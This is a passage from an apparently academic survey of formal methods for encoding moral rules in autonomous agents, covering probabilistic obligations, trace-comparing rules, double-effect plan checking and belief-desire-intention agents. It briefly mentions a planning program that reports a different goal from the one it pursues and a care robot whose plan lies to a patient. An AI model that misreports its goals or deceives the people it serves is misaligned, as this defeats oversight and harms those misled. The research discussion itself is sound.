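The study had only seven participants, and its task suited the method. "At most once in expectation" is a tolerance, which the duties principle lets people state directly. Tuning a penalty to meet that limit exactly is awkward, as it was in the horn example. The study is decent evidence that a limit on expected harm is easier to state as a limit than as a penalty, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of moral rules.

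### Obligations with probabilities

In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the rule itself includes probabilities. Once the policy is fixed, each state has a fixed probability of leading to each next state, so one can compute how likely the agent is to satisfy a temporal formula. The horn rule becomes P≤0.1(F awake), which means "the probability that the ward ever wakes is at most 0.1". This agrees with the limit on expected wakings when the ward can wake only once. If the ward could wake several times a night, the expected number would include every waking, but the PCTL formula would limit only the probability of at least one.

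Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build PCTL into a deontic logic, a logic of obligation. They want to distinguish what an agent does from what it ought to do, which LTL doesn't do. A deontic logic can also express what the agent ought to do after failing. For example, if the agent ought to keep the medicine cabinet full but hasn't, it ought to place an order.

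The logic, called Expected Act Utilitarianism, represents the future as a branching tree in which each complete branch, or "history", has a utility. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) had already defined obligations through optimal actions in such a tree. In the newer logic, an action is optimal if it has the highest expected utility, and the agent ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A.

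This definition applies to one choice at a time, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a strategic version, in which the agent ought to ensure A if every history that an optimal policy allows satisfies A. In their example, an agent makes two choices in a row, and A is certain only if it chooses correctly both times. If doing so has the highest expected utility, the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A. The single-choice definition gives it no such obligation at the first choice, because a wrong second choice could still prevent A.

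The main example is a drone that carries hazardous biological material across a windy city to a hospital. Its reward is 10 at the hospital and -1 everywhere else. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone another way. The shortest route passes a playground, which the drone must avoid with probability at least 0.75. No policy could guarantee compliance with a flat ban, since even the safest one avoids the playground with probability 0.998.

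The model checker computes the optimal policy, then deletes every action that this policy doesn't use and passes what remains to Storm, an existing program that checks PCTL formulas. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions, each reported obligation took 20 to 25 seconds to check on an ordinary computer.

If several policies are optimal, the definition requires all of them to comply, but the checker picks one by a tie-breaking rule. If sounding the horn and waiting earned a hospital robot the same reward, the tie-breaking rule would determine whether the robot "ought" to let the patients sleep.

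When the optimal policy fails the check, a second algorithm adjusts it in small steps. If the policy falls short of the required probability, the next step makes the drone more likely to avoid the playground; otherwise, it raises the expected reward. The unconstrained policy had an expected utility of 142. The adjusted policy's probability of avoiding the playground hovered around the required 0.75, with a utility of almost 120. Averaging the two kinds of step made avoidance nearly certain, with a utility slightly under 110.

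Another of their experiments shows why it can be worth checking a policy rather than its record of compliance. They trained agents on 24 random grids where coins earned a reward, but the agents were obliged to stay off cells containing them. A "shield" blocked any action that would violate this obligation, so an agent that learned only from the reward never violated it in training. When they evaluated that agent's policy without the shield, the average probability of compliance was below 0.2.

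The result also depends on the policy's memory. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried letting the drone cross the playground if it had stopped at a checkpoint for a safety inspection. The policy that visited the checkpoint had a utility below 40 because its actions depended only on the drone's current location, so it couldn't switch to the faster route after passing inspection.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) start from a compliant policy and change one state's action at a time, keeping only changes that preserve compliance and raise the value. They prove that this method ends at a policy that no single change can improve, though a better one may exist. The method found the best policy on a model with four states but stopped at a worse one on a model with six. Adding random changes helped, but for one rule even the best setting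 reached the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. The method also considers only deterministic policies, so at the hospital door it could do no better than always waiting.

### Whether these obligations restate the reward

Expected Act Utilitarianism has the odd result that the robot at the hospital door ought to wake the ward. Sounding the horn earns 3 and waiting earns 2, so the only optimal policy is to sound the horn, and the ward wakes in every history that policy allows.

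Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, find the same thing in "Cake or Death", a toy problem by Abel and colleagues. An agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them, but it can ask. If the answer is killing, killing earns a reward of 3. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if this reward defines morality, killing the three people is morally right.

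Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid this in practice because their obligations come from the design team's requirements, not from the drone's reward. The threshold should reflect how much risk the people affected will accept. The model checker checks whether the reward happens to produce the required conduct, and if it doesn't, the second algorithm changes the policy but not the reward. The new policy satisfies the PCTL formula inside the obligation, but by the logic's own definition the drone still has no obligation to avoid the playground, because the optimal policy for its reward hasn't changed.

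Makarova and Abbas suggest that an agent has an explicit reward for its mission and an implicit one for its duties, and that it meets its obligations by acting optimally for the implicit one. But assigning the implicit reward to each history requires a criterion for which histories are best, which the logical formula was supposed to provide. Their algorithm never constructs the implicit reward, and they acknowledge that this circularity seems to make it unnecessary, contrary to the basic premise that obligations derive from utilities.

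So an obligation derived from the task's reward restates that reward, and whoever writes the PCTL formula has to make the obligation moral. The derivation is still a useful test of the reward. A designer who finds that the drone's reward doesn't give it the intended obligation knows that training on this reward alone won't produce the right conduct.

### Rules that compare traces

A rule such as "wait as long outside a public ward as outside a private one" is a hyperproperty, because it relates one trace to another. HyperLTL extends LTL with "for all traces" (∀) and "for some trace" (∃), so that one formula can mention several traces. A strict version of the equal-treatment rule is:

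∀τ₁ ∀τ₂: if τ₁ and τ₂ start alike except for the type of ward, then G (horn in τ₁ ↔ horn in τ₂).

The robot violates this formula if it sounds its horn after two minutes outside a public ward but after ten minutes outside a private one.

The formula is too strict for a randomised policy. A robot that uses its horn with probability 0.1 at every door treats the wards equally, but in some traces it will use the horn at a public ward and not at a private one. For such a robot, the rule should compare the probabilities: π(public ward, horn) = π(private ward, horn). This is easy to check in a given policy but harder to put into the linear program, because each side is a ratio of occupancy measures, so the condition is generally not linear.

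Nashed and colleagues apply a related principle to the values of policies. They base it on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose as if they didn't know their own circumstances. The developer lists the features to ignore. In any two situations that are alike apart from these features, the policy's value to the agent and its value to another party may differ by at most a fixed tolerance. For example, this limits how much better a car merging into a single lane may do for itself than for the other drivers. The developer must model everyone whose interests count, which can be a lot of work.

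*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents to satisfy HyperLTL formulas. In its opening example, a firefighter and a medic move on a grid. For every path the firefighter takes, there must be a path for the medic that stays within two cells of the firefighter and enters no burning cell until the fire there is out. The method replaces "there is a path for the medic" with a function that computes the medic's path from the firefighter's. It then scores how close the resulting traces come to satisfying the formula and uses that score as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

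In one test, two robots had to reach their goals without occupying the same cell. Hsu and colleagues compared the same learning algorithm with their method, with a shield instead, and with neither.

| Map | Collisions, plain | Collisions, shield | Collisions, HypRL | Steps, shield | Steps, HypRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISR | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 17.4 | 7.58 |
| Pentagon | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 75.2 | 11.90 |
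| SUNY | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.5 | 12.48 |
| MIT | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 33.46 | 23.20 |

HypRL was much faster than the shield on three maps. On two maps it still had collisions, and on average more of them than the plain algorithm, though the margins of error are wide. Turning the formula into a reward encourages the learned policy to satisfy it but doesn't guarantee that it will. None of the tests involved equal treatment or any other moral comparison. For a rule that a hospital must not break, it would be safer to check the finished policy against the formula.

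### Different aims behind the same policy

A moral principle in Svegliato and colleagues' sense is a function of the policy, so identical policies always get the same verdict. Suppose two robots both sound their horn with probability 0.1 at a shut door and are quiet everywhere else. One wants the door open, while the other wants to wake the patients but holds back because it would lose its job if it sounded the horn more often. Both meet the limit of 0.1 and would fail a limit of 0.05. PCTL formulas and hyperproperties can't distinguish the robots either, because the same policy in the same hospital produces the same traces with the same probabilities.

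Knoks and Slavkovik call what is missing "fittingness", a separate normative category that concerns whether an agent gets things right in how it responds to a situation. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders only to look good doesn't get things right in this sense.

The robots in versions A and B can have the same policy too, so a rule that treats means and side effects differently must also depend on the robot's goal and world model.

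## Writing the rule over the plan

"Don't get a door open by waking patients" is a rule about how a plan works, so checking it requires testing whether the plan depends on the patients waking up. Lindner and colleagues test this by removing the waking and checking whether the robot still reaches its goal.

### The planning task

Lindner and colleagues write a planning task as ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩, where V is the set of variables, A is the set of actions (including outside events), s₀ is the starting state and s⋆ is the goal. A fact is a variable paired with one of its values, such as "ward = awake".

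An effect may depend on a condition. In the trolley model, for example, pulling the lever moves it right if it points left, and left if it points right. Each outside event has a list of times at which it can happen. The agent can also take an "empty action", which changes nothing.

Facts and actions also have moral values, and the value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. An action's value can differ from the value of its effects. In the model of the footbridge case, where someone pushes a big man off a bridge to stop a tram that would otherwise kill five people, pushing has a value of −1 whatever it leads to.

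For the hospital, let an open door be worth 3, a woken ward −1, and everything else, including sounding the horn, 0. All three versions end in the same state, so the final value is 0 − 1 + 3 = 2 each time.

### Running a plan with a piece missing

Removing an effect can leave a later action without its precondition. In an earlier version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is for Bob and Alice both to have tea. It announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. The announcement makes both of them want tea, and the robot can serve only someone who wants it. To test whether Bob's wanting tea is a means to Alice's having it, we delete "Bob wants tea" from the announcement's effects. The robot then can't serve Bob. Under the usual rules of planning, a sequence with an impossible step isn't a plan, so we couldn't tell whether Alice would still get tea.

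They therefore change the rules for these counterfactual runs. If an action's precondition doesn't hold, the robot skips the action, the state stays the same, and the run continues. Here the robot skips Bob and serves Alice, so Bob's wanting tea is a means to his own tea but not to hers.

In a plan π, a fact *m* is then a means to a goal fact *e* if:

- *e* holds in the final state of π, and
- for some set of the actions in π, deleting the effect *m* from those actions leads to a final state in which *e* doesn't hold.

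Under the rule against instrumental harm, a fact that has negative value and holds in the final state may not be a means to a goal fact.

### Five conditions and three robots

A plan satisfies Lindner and colleagues' version of the double-effect principle if it meets all five of these conditions:

| Condition | Version A | Version B | Version C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action in the plan is bad in itself | Yes (horn: 0) | Yes (horn: 0) | Yes (horn: 0) |
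| At least one goal fact is good | Yes (door open: 3) | Yes (door open: 3) | Yes (door open: 3) |
| No goal fact is bad | Yes | Yes | No (ward awake: −1) |
| No harm is a means to a goal fact | No | Yes | No |
| The final state has a positive value | Yes (2) | Yes (2) | Yes (2) |

In A, deleting "ward awake" from the effects of the horn leaves the ward asleep, so nobody calls the nurse and the door stays shut. The waking is therefore a means, and the plan fails. In B, the sensor still responds to the horn after the same deletion, so the door opens and the plan passes.

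C fails because one of its goals is a bad fact. It also fails the test for means, because deleting the waking leaves the goal "ward awake" unachieved. Read literally, the definition makes the waking a means to itself. The condition on goals is still needed. Suppose a fire alarm is about to wake the ward and the robot has "ward awake" among its goals. None of the robot's actions wakes the ward, so the test for means has nothing to delete, and only the condition on goals rules the plan out.

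The condition on the final state is weaker than the traditional demand for a proportionately grave reason, because it adds up the value of everything in the final state, including good facts that the plan did not bring about. If the model also contained a well-stocked pharmacy worth 50, a plan that did 40 worth of harm to open the door would end with a value of 3 − 40 + 50 = 13 and meet the condition.

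### Why the checker must try subsets

The definition includes the phrase "some set of the actions" because the same effect can occur more than once in a plan. Lindner and colleagues give two cases.

In one example, an agent wants to make an object visible, so it switches on a lamp and lights a candle. Each action has the effect "room illuminated". Deleting this effect from only one action changes nothing, because the other still lights the room. The checker finds that illumination is a means only when it deletes the effect from both actions.

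Always deleting every occurrence doesn't work either. Suppose a plan presses a toggle switch twice, turning a light on and then off, and the goal is for the light to be off. Deleting both presses leaves the light off, so the goal still holds, but deleting only one leaves the light on. Here the checker has to delete one occurrence and keep the other.

The verdict on the toggle case is debatable, because the agent could have reached its goal by leaving the switch alone. But if it presses the switch once, it needs to press it again.

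### A plan that does no harm but uses it

The same feature of the definition lets a plan pass Lindner and colleagues' "do no harm" principle but fail "no instrumental harm", and they construct an example. A plan passes "do no harm" if every harm in the final state would still be there whichever of the plan's actions were skipped, even all of them. The result is odd because one would expect "do no harm" to be the stricter rule, since "no instrumental harm" tolerates side effects.

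Their example uses abstract variables, but it applies to the hospital. Suppose a door controller compares two readings, "horn on" and "ward awake", and opens the door if both are true or both false. At the same moment, an alarm wakes the ward regardless.

| What happens | Readings | Door | Ward at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot sounds its horn | on, awake | opens | awake |
| The robot does nothing | off, asleep | opens | awake |
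| The robot sounds its horn, with the waking deleted | on, asleep | stays shut | awake |

The patients would be harmed even if the robot didn't sound the horn, so the plan does no harm in this sense. But the door would stay shut if the horn woke no one, so waking the patients is a means. "Do no harm" compares the plan with doing less, while the test for means compares it with a horn blast that wakes no one, which nobody could perform. That comparison is needed to separate A from B, but it can also lead us to condemn a robot for using a harm it didn't make worse.

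### The cost of checking

Lindner and colleagues work out how hard it is, in the worst case, to check a given plan against each principle. Two of these principles compare the plan with its alternatives. The utilitarian principle requires the plan's final state to be at least as good as any state the agent could reach. The "Asimovian" principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, rules out a plan if its final state contains a harm that another plan would have avoided.

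| Principle | What the checker must consider | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological (no action is bad in itself) | Each action once | Polynomial |
| Do no harm | Every way of skipping some of the actions | co-NP-complete |
| No instrumental harm | Every way of deleting a harmful effect from some of the actions | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same deletions, plus four quick conditions | co-NP-complete |
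| Utilitarian | Every state the agent could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | Every other plan that might avoid a harm | PSPACE-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time needed grows manageably with the size of the problem. For the deontological principle, the time is proportional to the length of the plan.

In a co-NP problem, a "no" is easy to confirm. Someone who claims that a plan uses harm as a means can name the deletions that make the goal fail, and a single run of the modified plan confirms it. To confirm a "yes", the checker has to rule out every set of deletions. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class, so probably no method is fast for every plan. PSPACE problems need only a manageable amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time, and computer scientists generally believe that the hardest of them are harder than co-NP-complete ones.

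The check is easier for a hospital robot than these results suggest, because the number of deletions to try depends on how often the same harm occurs in the plan, not on the plan's length. If the robot sounds its horn once, there is one deletion to try, but if it sounds it 20 times, there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 sets of deletions, each requiring one short simulation. Finding a plan is itself PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the double-effect check is no harder than that.

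The double-effect check takes less computation than the utilitarian check because it examines only the plan in hand. As a result, it can permit a plan whose bad effect was avoidable. Under one traditional formulation, from the New Catholic Encyclopedia and reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent who could attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. Lindner and colleagues' conditions don't include this requirement. If the robot in B also had a silent remote control for the door, its plan to sound the horn would still pass. To enforce the requirement, the checker would have to search through other plans, as it does for the Asimovian principle.

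### An explicit operator for intention

In this framework, what the agent intends is whatever appears in its goal or serves as a means to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead give intention a symbol of its own. In their logic, I(a, t, φ) means that agent *a* intends φ at time *t*, and there are similar operators for belief, knowledge and obligation. An action complies with their version of double effect if:

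- it isn't forbidden;
- its net benefit is greater than a threshold γ;
- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones;
- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

They argue that one can't infer an agent's intentions from its values alone. Suppose two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The cars may have the same values and the same options, but only the ordinary car complies with the rule. Someone may also value winning a million dollars without intending to win it, because they know they can't.

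A checker therefore needs access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider this trivial for a planning program, since its goal is an explicit input, although the check is worthless if the program reports a different goal from the one it pursues. They think it is impossible to verify a system that reveals only what it perceives and does.

The threshold makes their condition on benefits stricter than requiring a positive total. The condition also counts only what the action changes, up to a chosen time horizon, so a pharmacy that would be well stocked anyway can't offset harm to the patients. If the open door counts as an effect of the horn, the robot in B achieves a net benefit of 3 − 1 = 2 over one step. It would pass with the threshold of 0.5 used in their simulations, but not with a threshold of 2.5.

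Their test for means is also different. They delete every statement that mentions the objects involved in an effect, rather than the effect itself, then see whether the good effect still follows. If we remove the stone from a story in which someone throws a stone at a window, the window no longer breaks, so the throw was a means. They concede that this test is "far from perfect", for instance when both events involve the same object. In the hospital case, if the engineers call the door "the ward's door", removing the ward also removes the door, and B fails along with A.

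They simulated two trolley cases with two people on the main track. Their program allowed the agent to divert the trolley but not to push someone in front of it, and pushing failed only the condition on means. The proofs for that condition took under half a second in each case.

For planners, they sketch a simpler definition: one effect is a means to another if the first is a precondition of some action and the second results from a later action. Lindner and colleagues use the tea robot as a counterexample. The robot serves Bob and then Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition of serving him, so the definition makes it a means to Alice's getting tea.

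Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also include the condition that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way. They leave it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what would be true in other situations. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) reuses the same conditions for a program that decides whether to lock a gun, but still leaves this condition to future work.

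### Explaining a verdict to users

Checking a plan against explicit conditions lets a program report which ones failed. For the footbridge plan, it can report that pushing someone is bad in itself and that the big man's death is used as a means. A "do no harm" checker would also reject the plan, but only because the push causes a death.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, distinguish sufficient reasons from necessary ones. If a plan contains two actions that are bad in themselves, either is sufficient to make the plan impermissible, so an explanation that mentions just one would be true. But a user who removed only that action would still have an impermissible plan. The program therefore also computes what would have to change to make the plan permissible, which here means avoiding both actions.

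Users can also ask why the robot chose one course of action rather than another. The program adds the user's suggestion to the planning task as a constraint, finds a plan that satisfies it, checks the original and new plans against the same principle and reports the difference. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, give the example of a care robot that wants an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him or lie that it will be decommissioned if he doesn't stay healthy. If a supervisor asks why the robot lies instead of begging, the program reports that the original plan is impermissible "because lying to Frank is bad" and that the alternative is permissible because begging is not bad.

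Someone in the hospital might ask the robot in A why it is waiting instead of sounding its horn. A suitable answer would be, "Waiting is permissible because it wakes nobody, but sounding the horn is impermissible because the door would open only if the patients woke up."

For a user study in the 2022 paper, researchers recruited 300 people and excluded those who took less than three minutes or more than thirty, which left 245. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the lever case with an explanation based on one of three principles, then predicted its verdict on the footbridge case. Participants who read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing than did those who read the deontological or do-no-harm explanation. The deontological and utilitarian robots had both approved of pulling the lever, so the verdict alone can't explain the difference between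 those two groups. Explanations that also covered the alternative influenced predictions slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The study didn't include double effect. Krarup and colleagues suggest that for a principle with several rules, people may need the principle explained as well as the verdict. That seems likely, because "the ward's waking was a means" won't mean much to a nurse who doesn't know why being a means matters.

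### Gaps in the deletion test

The robot in A fails because the engineers listed "ward awake" as a direct effect of sounding the horn. They could reasonably have modelled the hospital in other ways, and the robot would pass under some of those models.

They might have given the horn just one effect, "horn on", and added an outside event in which the ward wakes if the horn is on. Under the definition, the checker deletes effects only from the actions in the plan, which are all the agent's own. None of these actions now has the effect "ward awake", so the checker has nothing to delete. The door still opens, and the waking counts as a side effect. In Lindner and colleagues' own model of the lever case, the death of the man on the side track is an effect of the tram's advance, not of pulling the lever. Diverting the tram would therefore pass the test even if the man's body stopped it, as in Thomson's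 loop. The preliminary definition in the earlier version of the paper also covers the effects of outside events, and restoring that part would fix this problem.

The conditions have another gap when the horn wakes two wards and the patients in either one would call the nurse. If the checker deletes the waking of one ward, patients in the other still call her. Neither harm is therefore a means on its own, although the robot can't open the door without at least one of them. With each ward worth −1, the final value is 3 − 2 = 1, so the plan meets all five conditions. The rule then allows the robot to wake two wards to open the door, even though it forbids waking only one. The checker could avoid this absurd result by deleting several harmful facts at once.

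The test also covers only harms that are still there at the end. If the patients go back to sleep before the robot finishes its delivery, the final state contains no woken ward and A passes. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a permanent record of each harm, such as "ward has been woken". This works for "do no harm", because skipping the horn removes the record too. It isn't enough for the rule against instrumental harm, because the nurse responds to the patients being awake, not to the record. If the checker deletes only the record from the horn's effects, the door still ends up open, so it would have to delete the waking as well.

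### The problem of closeness

In the original model, the robot in A can't say that it needed only the noise, not the waking, because the nurse comes only if the ward is awake. A better excuse would be that it needed the patients awake but didn't need them to lose any sleep. Suppose the engineers list two effects of the horn, "ward awake", worth 0, and "patients lose sleep", worth −1. If the lost sleep is deleted, the ward is still awake, so the nurse comes and the door opens. The lost sleep now counts as a side effect, so the robot passes.

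The problem of closeness is that an agent can often describe its means so narrowly that the harm falls just outside the description. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) discusses a "sophisticated" terror bomber who needs the civilians only to appear dead, so that their actual deaths could be a side effect. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, someone agrees to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He protests that he intended to kill a mammal, not a human being.

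The problem does not appear in Lindner and colleagues' footbridge model because the model uses a single variable for the big man, with the values "on bridge" and "dead on track". If the checker deletes his death, he is back on the bridge and the tram kills the five. With separate variables for where he is and whether he is alive, deleting his death leaves him on the track, where he still stops the tram. Pushing him would then fail the check only because the modellers gave the push itself a value of −1.

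The obvious remedy is to treat a harm as intended if it is close enough to the means. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, in *Quinn on Double Effect*, open with a Talmudic saying that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. But this remedy can rule out self-defence that followers of Aquinas want to permit. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. If the terror bomber intends to kill civilians as a means of making them appear dead, the defender may equally intend to kill the attacker as a means of incapacitating him.

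The philosopher Warren Quinn looks at how the victims are involved, not at whether the harm to them is useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he asks whether the agent deliberately involves people in something to further its purpose precisely through their involvement, and whether they are harmed at least partly as a result. The big man's presence on the track is useful and he dies because of it, so it makes no difference whether his death can be separated from his presence there. Likewise, the robot in A uses the patients by getting them to call a nurse, and they lose sleep as a result.

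A program could approximate this by labelling each fact with the people it concerns and running the deletion test on all of them, including the neutral ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test already does something similar, since removing the big man removes his body from the track. Quinn's principle covers more cases than ordinary double effect, including some that seem permissible, such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to shield others. Quinn accepts this because he thinks direct involvement needs a greater benefit to justify it, but isn't absolutely forbidden.

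*What have I done?* proposes a different criterion, our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. On this view, the zoo killer can't redescribe shooting a man as shooting a mammal. A planner has this understanding only if people put it into the model, and people's judgments about intention may already reflect moral disapproval, as Knobe found. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that no clear resolution has emerged. A hospital can still settle known cases by deciding in advance which facts the checker must treat as one harm.

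### A smart home that would not evacuate

Dividing effects too coarsely can also lead to a wrong verdict, as it did in a real program. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a simulated smart home that had to evacuate people from a fire at night. It could turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. People needed the lights on to see, and they could not leave without seeing. Getting everyone to safety was worth 10, while having the lights on was worth −1 because it consumed electricity.

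Turning on the lights and evacuating would have produced a total of 9. But the lights were a bad effect and a means to the evacuation, so the double-effect checker rejected the plan. The developers hadn't expected this, and those who had worked on the original system couldn't agree on how to resolve it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the lights as neutral and their use of electricity as a side effect.

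Separating the lost sleep from the waking cleared the robot in A in the same way. Nothing in the formal definition makes this separation legitimate for electricity but not for sleep. Whoever writes the world model has to decide which bad effects may be treated as downstream, and that is a moral judgment.

A better repair might be to apply the condition on means only to certain harms. Double effect is about grave harms, whereas Lindner and colleagues' version forbids using any fact with a negative value as a means, even if the value is only slightly negative. The hospital could keep a short list of harms that a robot may never use as means and count electricity only in the total. Even for serious harms, the condition can be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions surgeons who amputate a limb to save a life. The loss of the limb is a means, yet most people think the operation is permissible.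 Allowing it would require a further exception, perhaps for harms that the patient accepts for their own benefit.

Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a model. Many people would have approved this one without noticing the consequence. They recommend also testing specific scenarios with a known right answer, such as whether the home always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night. The daytime test wouldn't have revealed the fault, because people could see without the lights.

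Testing against scenarios can reveal bad divisions of effects, but the model may also be wrong. If it lists a sensor on a door that has none, the checker approves the robot's plan as a case of B, but the patients wake up and get the door opened, as in A. If it leaves out the fact that the horn can be heard in the ward, the plan passes even the rule "do no harm". The hospital can catch some of these errors by comparing the model's predictions with what happens at each door.

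### Uncertain outcomes

Lindner and colleagues assume that each action has a fixed result. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their own formalisation cannot handle uncertainty either, although *Strength Factors* (2017) adds an uncertainty system to the same family of logics.

Kolker and colleagues plan with probabilities. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house. If he waits for his next delivery, he has a 0.4 chance of surviving each of the next two hours, and so a 0.4² = 0.16 chance of surviving both. If he takes Carla's insulin, both of them live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

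For each possible outcome, the program checks whether Hal could defend his decision afterwards. He can't if a different action could have avoided the moral violation and had a lower probability of causing it. The program chooses the action with the lowest probability of ending in an outcome he couldn't defend. Kolker and colleagues describe this procedure with utilities and with duties, neither of which requires a test for means.

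It isn't obvious how to extend the deletion test to such cases. Suppose the door sensor works 90% of the time, and when it doesn't, the woken patients get a nurse to open the door 80% of the time. Sounding the horn opens the door with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. With the waking deleted, the probability is 0.9. The waking is a means if a means is anything that makes the goal more likely, but not if a means is something without which the goal would certainly fail. The first definition also counts many effects that we would normally call lucky side effects.

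A more promising test might be whether the planner would still choose the horn if waking the patients did nothing to help open the door. With a 90% chance that the sensor would open it, the planner probably would. If the sensor worked only 10% of the time, waking the patients would raise the chance of an open door from 10% to 82%, and the robot would clearly be relying on them.

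## Writing the rule over goals, beliefs and reasons inside an agent program

The deletion test works out an agent's means from its plan and a world model. Some agent programs also store the agent's beliefs and goals as separate data items, so a rule can refer to them directly.

### Belief-desire-intention agents

These programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which grew out of Bratman's account of intentions as parts of plans. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The agent also has a library of plans, which a programmer usually writes in advance.

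In Gwendolen, one of the languages for writing such agents, a plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, such as gaining a goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and the body lists the steps to take. The robot in version A of the hospital case, which relies on the patients to call a nurse, might have two plans:

```
+!door_open  : {~B sensor} ← +!ward_awake, wait
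+!ward_awake : {true}      ← sound_horn
```

Here "+!" means "add this goal", "B" means "believes" and "~" means "not". When the robot gains the goal of having the door open, it collects the plans whose trigger matches the goal and whose guard is true, selects one and puts its steps on a stack. The first step adds a new goal, to wake the ward. This goal triggers the second plan. Its only step goes on top of the stack, so the robot sounds its horn and then waits. Between steps, the robot checks its sensors and updates its beliefs. An agent with several intentions has a stack for each and takes a step from each in turn.

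The robot in version B, which relies on the door's sound sensor, needs only one plan:

```
+!door_open : {B sensor} ← sound_horn
```

### Adding beliefs and goals to temporal logic

AJPF is a model checker for agent programs. It checks a formula against every possible run of a program. Its property language, which Dennis and colleagues set out in full, adds five operators to linear temporal logic. "Always" is written □ here because G now stands for "goal".

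| Formula | When it is true |
| --- | --- |
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| A f | The last action to change the environment was the agent's action f |
| P f | f is true in the environment and the agent could perceive it |

The rule "Don't set out to wake patients" becomes □ ¬G ward_awake, or "at every moment, waking the ward is not one of the robot's goals". The robot in A violates this as soon as it starts its first plan, the robot in B never violates it, and the robot in C violates it from the start because it has waking the ward as a goal in itself.

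The intention operator could miss C, although it looks like the natural choice for this rule. If that robot deals with the door first, the horn wakes the ward before the robot has selected any plan for its second goal. The robot then never intends, in AJPF's sense, to wake the ward, even though it had that goal all along.

Like an ordinary checker, AJPF evaluates each formula over a trace, but each state in the trace is a program state that includes the agent's beliefs, goals and selected plans. The three versions have different internal traces, so a formula over goals can separate them, which no formula over horn, ward and door could do. To check such a formula, the hospital needs access to the program as the robot's ordinary log isn't enough.

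AJPF checks all the runs by executing the program on a special version of the Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try another branch. Dennis and colleagues first work out what information could reach the agent from outside, then have the checker try every combination. The result holds for any sensor readings, so nobody has to model how patients or nurses behave. The drawback is the large number of states, since even ten yes-or-no readings allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at a single moment.

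### When the means is missing from the goals

The goal formula catches the robot in A only because the programmer made waking the ward a goal in its own right. The programmer could have written one plan instead of two:

```
+!door_open : {~B sensor} ← sound_horn, wait
```

This robot behaves exactly like the first one and still gets through only because the patients call a nurse. It passes the check because waking the ward never appears among its goals. The programmer expected the horn to wake the patients and the patients to call a nurse, but left that reasoning out of the program. The deletion test would still catch the robot, provided the world model includes the nurse.

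A rule can also constrain the robot's beliefs. The formula □ (A sound_horn → B sensor) requires the robot to believe that the door has a sensor if it has just sounded its horn. This resembles the earlier trace rule, which allowed the horn only at doors with sensors, but a robot that sounds its horn while wrongly believing that there is a sensor breaks only the trace rule.

The condition A sound_horn stays true until another action changes the environment, so a robot would violate the formula if it sounded its horn in good faith, saw the door stay shut and then gave up its belief. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) lists a later version of the language with an extra operator, ID, for the intention to take an action. The formula □ (ID sound_horn → B sensor) solves the problem by checking the belief while the robot still intends to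 sound the horn.

### Ranked concerns for an unmanned aircraft

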